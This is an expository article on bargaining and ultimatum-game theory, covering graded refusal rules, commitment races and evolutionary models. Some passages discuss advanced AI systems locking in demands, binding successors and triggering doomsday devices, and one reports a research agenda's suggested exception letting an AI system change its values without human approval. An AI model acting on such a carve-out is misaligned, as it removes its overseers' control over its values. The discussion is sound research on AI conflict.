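Rachmilevitch's own family of rules lets the designer choose how severely to treat the greedier player. Suppose A demands a, B demands less, and the total exceeds 1. A then receives λa/(1 + a), where λ is between 0 and 1, and B receives the rest. If that would give B more than it asked for, DD1 applies instead. With λ at 0 the rule is DD1, and a higher λ is more lenient. For every λ below 1, the only equilibrium is 50:50. At λ = 1, two nearly identical greedy demands get nearly identical payoffs, but it is also an equilibrium for one or both players to demand the whole dollar. At λ = 0.99, the incentive to demand less is still weak. If both players demand the whole dollar and get half, either can gain at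 most half a cent by asking for less.

The table applies the rules to the two laboratories' honest claims of 0.52 and 0.50, and to a pair of very greedy demands. In each cell, the payoff of the player with the higher demand comes first.

| Rule | Demands 0.52 and 0.50 | Demands 0.99 and 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand game | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DD1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Anbarci's reduction | 0.499 and 0.481 | 0.010 and 0.020 |
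| Second chance, proposal accepted | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Second chance, proposal refused | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Rachmilevitch, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Rachmilevitch, λ = 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.497 and 0.503 |

For small disagreements around an even split, Rachmilevitch's rules all coincide with DD1 and waste nothing. DD1 looks ideal for the laboratories when both demands are fixed, as in the table, but it rewards undercutting. If one player sincerely insists on 0.60, a calculating partner can ask for 0.599 and get it, leaving the sincere player with 0.401. Under Anbarci's rule, the partner's best reply is to ask for 0.5, which gives the partner 0.417 and the sincere player 0.48. Together they lose about a tenth of the dollar, but the partner has no reason to undercut.

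These designs also depend on the players caring about money in a simple way. *Reasonable Nash demand games* (2021) extends Brams and Taylor's conditions to bargaining over utilities in general, and shows that a game can then satisfy all the conditions and still have no equilibrium, even if the players can randomise.

### What carries over to an agent's own rule

In all of these models, each player would take 0.9 if it could, and the players end up at one half because their interests balance there. None asks for 0.52 because it thinks that share is right. Suppose instead that the two laboratories play Nash's smoothed game and insist on their honest claims of 0.52 and 0.50. The table gives their chance of failing to agree, using the formula for h in the worked case, beside that of two calculating players.

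| Width of the uncertain zone, w | Calculating players fail | Laboratories fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 98% |

As the boundary becomes sharper, calculating players do better because they adjust their demands to it, while the laboratories do worse because they don't. Nash's result concerns the limit as w goes to zero, where sincere players lose almost everything, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer a sharp rule unless its partners will adjust their demands in response.

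The models also can't determine what an agent should regard as fair. Nash's smoothing can select a division because the chance of agreement hardly changes at first as the total passes 1. The graded rule instead has a corner at f, where the chance of refusal immediately starts to rise at a nonzero rate, as in the straight-line example that left many equilibria in place. With any positive margin, a proposer who knows the rule will demand exactly f, whether f is 0.5 or 0.1.

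DD1, by contrast, pushes players towards an even split whatever they consider fair. If both laboratories agreed that 62.5:37.5 was fair because one had fewer samples, and claimed those shares, they would receive them. But the laboratory claiming 37.5 could raise its claim to 62 and get it. DD1 therefore suits a pair only if they would accept equality as the standard.

Under DD1, the referee takes the excess from the higher claimant and gives it to the other, so nothing is wasted, whereas a responder who refuses an offer loses its own share too. In Nash's and Rasmusen's models, talks end by chance, so nobody has to decide to end them. A responder with a graded rule has to make that decision itself, even though it would get more by accepting the offer.

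## Will the other side respond to the rule?

Once the proposer has offered 48 hours, the responder can't change the offer, and refusing it means giving up those 48 hours. Either rule deters unfair offers only if the proposer expects the responder to follow it and adjusts its offer. But the proposer may think the responder is bluffing, or it may have fixed its demand before it knew anything about the responder.

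### What makes a refusal believable?

A responder following a graded rule is still tempted to accept. It refuses a 52:48 split only about one time in 26, but when it does refuse, it loses 48 hours, just as it would under a hard cutoff.

Reputation can make the loss worthwhile. Suppose proposers offer 50 hours to a responder known for refusing unfair offers, and 10 hours to one known for accepting anything. The reputation is then worth 40 hours per deal, so giving up 48 hours leaves the responder better off if it preserves the reputation for at least two more deals. If nobody will ever hear of the refusal, the responder gains nothing from it.

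A reputation for following a graded rule is harder to check. A single accepted offer of 48 hours proves that a responder has no cutoff at 50. But a responder still following a graded rule with m at 0 would accept 76 such offers in a row about one time in twenty, so observers need a very long record to notice that a responder has stopped refusing. They can notice sooner if the offers are grossly unfair, because a responder still following the rule would accept five 9:1 splits in a row about one time in twenty.

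A responder can also set up a penalty for breaking its word, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it accepts an unfair offer. If the penalty is k, accepting an unfair offer of 1 − x yields 1 − x − k, so the responder will refuse only if the offer is no larger than k. If k is 0.30 and the responder announces a cutoff of 0.50, its real cutoff is 0.30, and a proposer who knows this will offer slightly more than that. A weak commitment therefore deters very unfair offers but not offers just below the announced cutoff, which the responder would lose the most by refusing.

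Tatur's economies, in which an agent can break a social norm at a cost to itself, raise the same question of which divisions a limited cost can protect. A graded rule needs much less protection than a hard cutoff, provided that somebody else rolls the die. Suppose an escrow agent rolls it and carries out the result, and the responder can dismiss the escrow agent at cost k, but only before the roll. By not doing so, the responder gives up its chance of refusal times the offer, or

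(1 + m)(x − f)(1 − x)/x

For a 52:48 split with m at 0, the responder's expected loss from following the graded rule is 1.8 hours. The loss is largest when x is √f, where it equals (1 + m)(1 − √f)². With f at one half and m at 0, the maximum is 0.086, or 8.6 hours, at a demand of about 0.71. A deposit of nine hours would hold the responder to the graded rule against every offer, while a hard cutoff at 50 hours needs a deposit of 50 hours. With m at 1, the graded rule needs about 17 hours. If the responder can still back out after seeing the roll, the graded rule loses this advantage.

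Among people, emotion may help make a threat to refuse credible. Yudkowsky notes that experimental subjects almost always accept $5 out of $10 and refuse more often as the offer falls, so a proposer who faces a person has good reason to take the threat seriously. *Credible Threats* (2025) offers one explanation. In standard game theory, a message sent before play doesn't change the payoffs, so stating a threat doesn't make it credible if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. The paper instead uses psychological game theory, in which payoffs also depend on what the players believe. A player who makes a threat and expects the other to heed it is frustrated when the other ignores it, and this frustration can make carrying out the threat worthwhile. A responder offered 48 hours of machine time, though, would refuse out of frustration only if the frustration mattered more to it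 than those hours.

Software agents may have a better option if they can read each other's source code, because a proposer can then check that the responder's program really will refuse. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the researchers behind the Pareto meet minimum result, points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this doesn't require an unusual theory of rational choice. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions can still run a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. More flexible programs use mathematical logic to verify that the other program will cooperate.

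An agent might also refuse without any external commitment because it chooses whole policies instead of single actions. It picks the policy that would serve it best, given that proposers may predict its choice, and follows that policy when an offer arrives. This is roughly what Yudkowsky means by logical decision theory. Choosing this way makes refusal reasonable from the responder's point of view, but the proposer still has to recognise what sort of agent it is facing. It also doesn't determine how much the responder will insist on. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky observes that such a responder could hold out for $9 against a proposer who simply chooses the best response to the responder's policy. The outcome is less straightforward when both sides choose whole policies.

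### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

Game theorists often define a threat as an announcement that an agent will respond to some action in a way that hurts both the other side and itself. Both "I will refuse anything under 50 hours" and "I will refuse 48 hours one time in 26" fit this definition. This is awkward for anyone who also believes that rational agents should ignore threats, because a proposer who ignored them would keep offering 48.

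*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, challenges the forum's usual understanding of these principles. One possible defense is to restrict them to agents that predict each other perfectly. The post replies that Yudkowsky set out the graded rule in dath ilan, an invented society of humans, so the rule is evidently meant for people too.

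On payoffs alone, there is a strong case for calling refusal a threat. A buyer might tell a supplier, "Cut your price by 5% or I'll go elsewhere." If the buyer has found a cheaper supplier, this is useful information for the first supplier. If the buyer has no alternative and would lose by leaving, the statement makes sense only as a way to change the supplier's behaviour. A responder who refuses 48 hours and gets nothing is like the buyer with no alternative.

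The case against starts from what each side would have had if the two had never met. Suppose a laboratory owns a machine and a vandal promises to smash it unless the laboratory hands over half the hours. As in the original example, the two either divide 100 hours or get nothing. But the owner would have had all 100 hours if the vandal didn't exist, while the proposing laboratory in the original example would have had none without its partner's money. The owner therefore has good reason to avoid the meeting, while the proposer has reason to seek it out, even with a responder who sometimes refuses.

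*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a related argument by Yudkowsky. He argues that behaving like a rock is easy, so a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless somebody will accept a loss to punish its way of making decisions. An agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats, since nobody bothers to threaten a rock.

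The rock argument shows why an agent should want to ignore vandals' threats, but it is less help with refusals. A responder would have no reason to turn down 48 hours from a rock that always offered 48, because refusing would never raise the offer. Refusing makes sense only because proposers can respond to it, just as a vandal's threat makes sense only because its target can respond.

Comparing the outcome with never having met distinguishes the responder from the vandal, but not a fair responder from a greedy one. A responder who demands 90 hours and refuses anything less still leaves the proposer with ten hours that it wouldn't otherwise have had. To condemn that demand, we have to say that the proposer deserved more than ten, which brings back the fairness standard. Judged by the payoffs, then, a refusal is a threat, and its defence is that the other side can avoid it by giving no more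 than a fair share. That defence will persuade a proposer who shares the responder's standard, but one who sincerely believes a 52:48 split is fair may think the responder is extorting two hours.

The graded rule reduces the losses from this dispute, because a proposer who dismisses the refusal as an illegitimate threat and keeps demanding 52 will still usually get a deal. With a hard cutoff, both sides get nothing because they disagree about what counts as a threat.

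### Agents that commit without looking

A proposer can also fail to respond to the rule because it committed to a strategy before hearing it. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who hears the responder's curve and replies that it committed to its own algorithm before it knew whom it would play, and that its offer is 20%. If the pie is $10, a responder that follows its rule with m at 0 accepts with probability 5/8 and expects $1.25, while one that accepts for certain gets $2.

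One reply is that the responder applies the same refusal probabilities no matter when the proposer decided, so locking in an unfair offer never earns the proposer more than a fair offer would. Any agent who understood this would see no point in committing early.

Discussions of bargaining between advanced AI systems often include the proposal that agents should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it assumes too much about the other side. Even if all the agents that adopt it agree on what is fair, it settles bargaining only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the others choose their policies as a best response to it. DiGiovanni finds neither condition plausible.

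Near-universal adoption would be hard to arrange because agents may have to commit before they can communicate. Each agent would then have to reason that the others think as it does, so that by choosing the Fair Policy it in effect chooses for them too. This works only if all the agents reason very similarly. Two agents could accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other or take different shortcuts when calculating. They may also have to bargain over high stakes long before they are as capable as they could be.

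Competition or reflection may not lead all agents to bargain in the same way, because the most effective way depends on whom an agent bargains with. An agent that has mostly met partners who give in has learned that high demands work, while one that has mostly met stubborn partners has learned that they don't. Both can be highly capable and have drawn the right conclusion from their own experience.

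The other condition is that the counterpart looks at the responder's policy and chooses its best response to it. DiGiovanni asks why the responder should be confident of this when it doesn't adapt its own policy to the counterpart's. The responder refuses to adapt because an agent that adapts to whatever the other demands can be exploited. The counterpart can reason the same way, decide that many agents will give in to a demand that can't change, and make a high demand regardless of the responder's policy.

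In the commitment race problem, each side wants to settle its demand before it learns the other's, because knowing the other's demand would tempt it to yield. If both succeed, they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Driving straight ahead may have been an agent's best choice given what it expected, even though both drivers would have preferred almost any agreement to the crash. Choosing whole policies doesn't help, because an agent that deliberately ignores information that would weaken its position also ignores what would have prevented the crash.

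A reader suggested that an agent might hold back from making a high demand because it can simulate the other agent, or because experience shows that most agents accept only roughly fair divisions. DiGiovanni agreed that both are possible, but replied that the agent with the high demand can reverse this reasoning and expect others to adjust their demands to its own. If some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everybody is risky.

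DiGiovanni accepts that fair demands are safer than greedy ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. Greedy demands therefore probably won't be the norm, and smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall. The objection is to the stronger claim that a fair refusal rule guarantees they will avoid it. DiGiovanni would advise developers against training AI systems to follow the Fair Policy with no other safeguards.

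### What happens when both demand 60%?

Suppose first that only the proposer has locked in a demand of 0.60, while the responder thinks an even split is fair. The last column of the table gives the fraction of partners who would have to give in completely for locking in 0.60 to earn the proposer more than demanding 0.50, if the other partners all follow the rule in that row.

| Responder's rule | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Pushovers needed for locking in to pay |
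|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| Graded, m = 1 | 0.40 | 0.267 | 50% |
| Graded, m = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.327 | 9% |
| Graded, m = 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.333 | 1% |

The hard cutoff is the strongest deterrent, but it also causes the largest losses when deterrence fails. Deterrence depends on the fraction of pushovers the proposer expected when it committed to its demand, and that expectation may have been wrong. If the proposer overestimated the fraction, the demand has already been made, and the responder's rule now determines only how much both sides lose. Refusing can still be worthwhile if later proposers will learn of it.

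Now suppose both agents lock in 0.60. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes how this could happen to two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60%. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. If each successor has to insist on 60% or nothing, both get nothing.

The agents do better if each also locks in a graded answer to the other's demand. Suppose each thinks the other deserves 0.40. With m at 0, each yields to a demand of 0.60 with probability 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. If one yields, it gets 0.40 and the other gets 0.60. If both yield, each takes the 0.40 that the other was willing to leave it, and 0.20 goes unused. If neither yields, they get nothing. Writing q for the chance that each agent yields, each expects

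0.4q + 0.6q(1 − q)

| Answer to the other's demand of 0.60 | Chance of yielding | Chance that neither yields | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Graded, m = 1 | 33% | 44% | 0.267 |
| Graded, m = 0.1 | 63% | 13% | 0.393 |
| Graded, m = 0 | 67% | 11% | 0.400 |

When the margin m is 0, an agent expects 0.40 whether it yields or refuses, so it loses nothing on average by following the rule. When m is positive, it would do slightly better by always yielding, so it needs some commitment to keep refusing.

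Agents have to include the graded answer in their commitment from the start, but each has a reason to leave it out. If the other side yields two thirds of the time, an agent that never yields does as well as one that follows the rule. If the other side yields more often, the agent that never yields does better. The agenda describes the same problem with a softer promise, in which an agent drops its demand of 60% if it finds the other has made an incompatible demand. An agent that expects its counterpart to exploit this promise will prefer a demand with no exceptions.

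### Friendly and Clippy

Agents also have to be willing to use the two-sided procedure, in which each accepts outcomes that are a little worse for both than the one it considers fair. DiGiovanni concedes that once both have agreed to use it, they avoid conflict and neither gains by demanding more, but the problem arises earlier, when they decide whether to use it.

DiGiovanni's example has an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is very confident that Friendly would back down without a fight if there were no procedure, and Clippy doesn't much mind a fight anyway. It also expects that if it joins the procedure, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and will make a more aggressive demand. Clippy therefore doesn't join. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but showing this would take a separate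 argument.

Suppose Clippy demands 70 out of 100 and expects a 90% chance that Friendly will give in. If a clash leaves Clippy with nothing, it expects 63 on average. Suppose the procedure would instead give Clippy 40 after a clash. If Friendly were still 90% likely to give in, Clippy would expect 67 and would want to join. But if Friendly, knowing that a clash had become less harmful, stood firm half the time, Clippy would expect only 55.

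Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins than if it stays out. Clippy would then expect 67 from joining, and both sides would be better off if they clash. But Clippy has to believe the promise, which is harder to verify than most. Once Clippy has joined, it can observe what Friendly demands but not what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, especially if Friendly has learned new information since. Reading Friendly's code today may not show how it would have behaved next month under different beliefs. DiGiovanni adds that the remedy also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision. For instance, if Friendly takes joining as a sign of weakness, it may want to demand more for that reason alone.

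A graded rule used by one side avoids this problem because the other side doesn't have to join anything. But the rule can still cause large losses for both sides when the other side has committed to a very high demand.

### Making failure less costly

If agents can't agree on what is fair and can't be sure of influencing each other's demands, they can still try to make a breakdown less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The usual method is to keep bargaining as though failure would be as damaging as before, but to replace it with a milder outcome. DiGiovanni considers this the closest thing to a general solution for bargaining problems, though not a certain one.

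One version is a renegotiation program. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%. Under their original programs, they fail to agree and the second agent triggers a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then fall back on a contest for control without the device, and neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

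Another version gives an agent a surrogate goal. Suppose the agent starts to care about a worthless token and is just as likely to give in to a threat against the token as to a threat against something valuable. A threatener then loses nothing by threatening the token instead. If the agent refuses, a threatener that follows through destroys only the token.

These improvements need conditions because they interact with refusal rules. Suppose a proposer demands 0.60 from a responder whose standard is 0.50, with m at 0, and they arrange for each to get 0.30 if the responder refuses. If neither changes its behaviour, the proposer's expected share rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the responder's from 0.333 to 0.383. But with this fallback, the proposer gains by overdemanding unless the responder refuses more often, so the responder has to lower its chance of acceptance from 5/6 to 2/3. Its expected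 share is then 0.367, which is still more than the 0.333 it would get without the fallback.

A hard cutoff at 0.50 needs no such adjustment, because a proposer who would get 0.30 after a refusal would still rather have 0.50. The cutoff also loses much less with honest partners when failure is milder. After a sincere 52:48 offer, the laboratories would lose 40 hours between them under the cutoff, instead of 100. A graded rule, adjusted for the new fallback, would lose 3.6 hours on average instead of 3.8, so it still does better than the cutoff, but by much less.

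The agenda sets out the conditions more generally. The agents have to settle on the same improvement when several are available, and each has to expect that joining is in its own interest. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that this holds under certain assumptions. According to the agenda, some of those assumptions need further work, including ones about agents' beliefs and about verifying what an agent would have done otherwise.

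Joining must not lead either side to raise its demands, which is the effect Clippy feared. The danger is similar to a driver taking more risks after buying insurance. The agenda distinguishes two versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. Foreknowledge independence is stricter in practice, because it rules out demands that an agent raised earlier because it expected its counterpart to join. We don't yet know which version counterparts would insist on.

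A surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. If the agent chooses its demands first, knowing that threats will later fall on the token, it no longer has a reason to moderate them. According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this is not overwhelmingly likely, because the systems or their developers might rule such improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a conflict then left no humans to ask, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for that case.

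## Which rules are stable under evolution?

Agents may choose a refusal rule by reasoning about it, but they may also inherit it, copy it from more successful agents or settle on it by trial and error. The rule then has to survive competition with laxer ones. Evolutionary game theory studies this competition, and its usual test is whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common.

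### How refusal erodes

A game with only two offers is enough to show the difficulty. The proposer either offers half the pie, which the responder always accepts, or offers a quarter and tries to keep 0.75. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, study this game with replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let u be the fraction of proposers who offer half, and y the fraction of low offers that responders accept. With the pie set to 1,

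change in u = u(1 − u)(0.5 − 0.75y)

change in y = y(1 − y)(1 − u)/4

A fair offer earns the proposer 0.5, and a low offer earns 0.75y on average, where y is the share of low offers that responders accept. Fair offers therefore spread as long as y is below 2/3, which means responders must refuse more than a third of low offers. This 2/3 threshold is the graded rule's f/x, with f at 0.5 and x at 0.75.

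The condition fixes only the average refusal rate. An average of 40% could mean that every responder refuses 40% of low offers, or that 40% of responders refuse all of them and the rest refuse none. Proposers face the same odds of refusal either way, as with random thresholds.

Accepting a low offer always earns a responder more than refusing it, so y rises whenever some proposers make low offers. If nobody makes them, u is 1 and y stops changing, because all responders get half the pie whether or not they would have accepted a quarter. Nothing then keeps y below 2/3, and it can drift, meaning that it changes through chance or copying errors while payoffs push it neither way. If half the responders in a finite population would accept low offers and no new types appear, there is a three in four chance that y will drift past 2/3 before it falls to zero. Above 2/3, proposers earn more from low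 offers than from even splits.

Occasional low offers speed this up. Along any path of the two equations, y²(1 − y)/u stays constant, which makes the effect of a disturbance easy to calculate. If everyone offers fairly, y is 0.5, and 10% of proposers switch to low offers, those proposers do badly and disappear. While they last, however, the accepting responders gain on the others, and y ends at about 0.565. A second disturbance of the same size pushes y past 2/3, and fair offers die out.

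For a population of all-or-nothing responders whose average matches a graded rule, the table gives the smallest fraction of proposers who would have to switch simultaneously to low offers to end fair offers permanently. The margin m acts as a buffer against such a switch.

| Margin matched | Low offers accepted | Switch that ends fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 66.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 63.3% | 0.7% |
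| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 50% |

Refusal erodes more slowly when each responder follows a graded rule than when each accepts or refuses all low offers, because selection needs differences between agents to work on. The average acceptance rate rises in proportion to the variance of the individual rates. If responders accept anywhere from 60% to 70% of low offers, evenly spread, their average rises about 270 times more slowly than in an all-or-nothing population with the same average. If they are all identical, it doesn't rise until a mutant appears. In this model, grading slows the change but doesn't alter its direction.

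### Noise among responders

Gale and colleagues then assume that in each period a small fraction of agents misreads the game and adopts a random strategy. Errors among proposers introduce low offers, which responders gain by accepting. Errors among responders pull y towards one half, which protects fair offers because one half is below 2/3.

Which effect wins depends on the ratio of the two noise levels, however small both are. A resting point with nearly all offers fair has to satisfy

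responder noise / proposer noise = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

and this has a solution only if the ratio is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, the population can settle with responders accepting 53% of low offers, and it will return there after a disturbance unless y passes about 64%. With a ratio below 5.8, low offers take over from every starting point.

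At the stable resting points, y lies between 50% and 59%. A graded rule with a margin between about 0.24 and 0.5 would refuse equally often, though here nobody is trying to deter anything. The protection is also accidental, because it depends on random refusal at even odds being enough to deter low offers. Gale and colleagues point out that if a low offer paid the proposer two and a half times as much as a fair one, it would be worth making even if only half the responders accepted, and no amount of responder noise would help. This can happen in an ultimatum game if f is 0.3, but not if f is one half, since nobody can keep more than twice that.

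*Learning To Be Imperfect* argues that responders should be noisier than proposers because agents take less care over decisions that matter less. A responder who wrongly refuses a tiny offer loses a tiny amount, while a proposer whose offer is refused loses nearly the whole pie. When almost every offer is fair, a responder's plan for unfair offers matters even less.

The main simulations use a pie of 40 units, with offers from 1 to 40. Each responder has a hard cutoff, also from 1 to 40, and at the start every offer and every cutoff is equally common. The most common offer at the end was

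- 9 units when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers,
- 7 when both were equally noisy,
- 2 or 3 when responders were a tenth as noisy, and
- 1 when they were a hundredth as noisy.

When the noise instead depended on how much each side had at stake, responders ended up 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers, and the common offer was 9 units in all sixteen versions.

No responder in these simulations follows a graded rule, but the population as a whole acts as if it did. With offers at 9, the surviving cutoffs are spread between 1 and 9, so more responders would refuse a lower offer. Refusals are rare because nobody makes those lower offers.

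An offer of 9 out of 40 is less than a quarter of the total, but Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember the number, because it depends on the assumption that confused responders pick every cutoff equally often. If confused responders favour cutoffs near zero, the final offer is lower. Making up to 95% of the confused agents choose an even split changes almost nothing, because responders with a cutoff of 20 earn nothing when everyone offers 9, so their rule doesn't spread. Gale and colleagues also expect that random shocks would eventually lead to minimal offers, but think this would take too long to matter for experiments.

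### Biased mutation

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (David Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes a different simulation, in which more generous offers evolved. Each of 100 agents had an offer and a cutoff between 0 and 1, and everyone played everyone else in both roles. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and occasionally an offspring received a new offer and cutoff drawn at random from the whole range. Average offers and cutoffs rose as the link between payoff and reproduction weakened, and reached the levels seen in experiments when the link was weak enough.

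In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) object that the results of both models come mostly from drawing mutants at random. Mutant cutoffs are drawn between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. If selection has brought cutoffs down to 0.1, the typical mutant will have a much higher one, so mutation keeps pushing cutoffs up whatever the payoffs are. Akdeniz and van Veelen reran the 2013 model with local mutations, in which an offspring's offer or cutoff differs from its parent's by at most 0.1. Average offers and cutoffs fell considerably. When they tested the model of Gale and colleagues in the same way, far more mutation was needed to reach similar levels.

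Weakening selection still raises the average offer and cutoff under local mutation, but Akdeniz and van Veelen explain why this doesn't help much. With no selection, offers and cutoffs drift over the whole range and average one half, so a modeller can get any average between nearly zero and one half by choosing the strength of selection. Under weak selection with rare mutations, nearly everyone also has the same cutoff at any given time, whereas cutoffs in real populations differ widely. This shared cutoff drifts over the generations almost independently of the offers, although offers in real societies are related to what their members will accept.

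Every model in which refusing can only hurt the refuser faces a further objection. Noise may preserve high cutoffs, but lower ones always do better, so zero should be the most common cutoff and higher cutoffs should be increasingly rare. But Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments and found more people with cutoffs between 0.25 and 0.5 than below 0.25.

They also tried responders who decide afresh about each offer. These responders care only about money but make mistakes, and make fewer when more is at stake. Their chance of accepting rises smoothly with the offer, from 50% at an offer of nothing, so this is a kind of graded acceptance. A graded rule with f at one half and m at 0 also accepts an offer of nothing half the time. In eleven pooled experiments, people accepted offers of nothing significantly less than half the time, which rules out the selfish, error-prone responder. A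 graded rule with a positive margin would pass this test.

### Letting proposers recognise a refuser

Responders can recover some of what they lose by refusing offers if proposers sometimes know whom they are dealing with. In a 2000 model by Martin Nowak and colleagues, a proposer who has seen a responder accept a poor offer makes it another one. Akdeniz and van Veelen generalise this model so that the proposer learns the responder's cutoff with a fixed probability, and how proposers use that knowledge also evolves. As that probability rises from zero, average cutoffs rise, and so do offers, even from proposers who know nothing about the responder.

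In the two-offer game, let r be the chance that the proposer recognises the responder's type. If fair offers are already standard, a responder who would accept a quarter gets a quarter when recognised and half otherwise, while a refuser always gets half. Any r above zero therefore favours refusal, so selection opposes drift towards acceptance.

Refusal is harder to establish in a population where everyone makes and accepts low offers. A lone refuser with a hard cutoff gets half the pie when recognised and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5r. The others get 0.25, so it does better than they do only if r is above 50%. A lone responder with a graded rule and a very small margin also gets half when recognised, but it still accepts two thirds of the low offers it receives when it isn't. It does better than the others once r is above about 25%, or about 27% with m at 0.1. The graded rule's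 advantage is smaller in practice than the gap between these thresholds, because a graded responder takes longer to establish a reputation.

If proposers always know the cutoff, the responder is in effect making the final offer, and in the simulations responders end up demanding nearly everything, so recognition doesn't favour fairness as such. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this would happen in reality, because a proposer moves first and can commit more easily than a responder. They take the chance of recognition as given, although responders with low cutoffs would prefer to hide them and might evolve ways to do so.

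### Models with probabilistic acceptance

In several models the responder accepts an offer with some probability, which seems closer to a graded rule. Ichinose and Sayama's Not Quite Ultimatum Game comes closest to comparing such a rule with a sharp cutoff. Each of its 1,000 agents inherits a typical offer and a typical cutoff, then draws its actual offer and cutoff each time from a bell curve around those values. The width of the curve ranges from 0, which gives sharp cutoffs, to 0.10. Mutations are small (at most 0.005), so the results don't depend on the kind of bias that Akdeniz and van Veelen criticise.

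After 10,000 generations, populations with hard cutoffs made low offers and accepted nearly anything. Wider curves led to much higher offers, because a proposer who can't be sure of the cutoff leaves some room for error. Typical cutoffs still stayed low, rising only when a refused proposer had a probability of about 0.8 or more of getting another try, because a responder could then wait for a better offer. When the chance of another try was moderate, offers fell slightly, because proposers risked less by making a low offer.

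The simulation compares blurred and sharp populations, but every member of a population has the same blur, which never evolves, so the simulation can't show whether a blurred responder would outcompete a sharp one. The blur is also unrelated to a responder's standard of fairness. It makes the responder refuse some offers above its typical cutoff and accept some below it.

da Silva, Valverde and Lamb (2015), in *Randomness and Arbitrary Coordination in the Reactive Ultimatum Game*, make the chance of acceptance equal to the offer, so that a responder accepts 30% of the pie 30% of the time. Proposers don't copy successful strategies. Each one lowers its offer by a fixed step after an acceptance and raises it by the same step after a refusal. Average offers converge to one half from any starting point.

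The reason is that stepping proposers stop moving, on average, at the offer that responders accept half the time. With this acceptance curve, that offer is one half, so the split is even but half the deals fail. Other curves lead to different offers. The table shows the results for the same proposers under the rules in this reference, with f set to one half.

| Responder's rule | Offer where proposers settle |
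|---|---|
| Accepts with probability equal to the offer | 0.50 |
| Hard cutoff at 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Graded, m = 1 | 0.33 |
| Graded, m = 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Graded, m = 0 | 0 |

A graded rule with m at 0 accepts every positive offer more than half the time, so proposers who judge only by their success rate keep cutting their offers until they reach zero. The rule works by making greedy demands unprofitable, but these proposers ignore profit. How proposers react to results matters as much as the acceptance curve. In the network version, da Silva and colleagues have each player make the same offer to several neighbours. The average offer settles near 0.16 if one acceptance out of four is enough to make a proposer cut its offer, and near 0.84 if the proposer waits for all four to accept.

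*A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game* (2019) keeps the chance of acceptance equal to the offer and adds competition between strategies. In one version, responders also compare the offer with what they would expect to earn as proposers.

Two papers from 2026 study repeated ultimatum games, but their agents follow fixed rules with no randomness. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026), the proposer offers either 0.5 or 0.05, the responder demands either 0.5 or 0.05, and each can base its choice on what the other did in the previous round. After each round, there is a fixed chance that another follows. A "complier" starts with 0.5 and then copies the other side's previous choice.

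A complying responder refuses an unfair proposer's first low offer and accepts all later ones. The unfair proposer earns nothing in the first round and 0.95 in each later one, while a fair proposer earns 0.5 in every round. If c is the chance of another round, the unfair proposer's average is 0.95c, so it does better than the fair one only if c is above 0.5/0.95, or about 53%. This is the same threshold, f/x, as before, because c is also the fraction of low offers that the responder accepts when later rounds count for less. One refusal at the start is therefore enough to make unfairness unprofitable in short games, but in longer games the responder must keep demanding half in every round.

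A pair in which both sides comply can resist consistently unfair agents only if c is below this value, while a complying proposer paired with a responder who always demands half can resist them at any c. But no fair pair met the stability test against all three unfair pairs that Mandal and colleagues considered. In finite populations with mutation, fairness was more common when the games were short.

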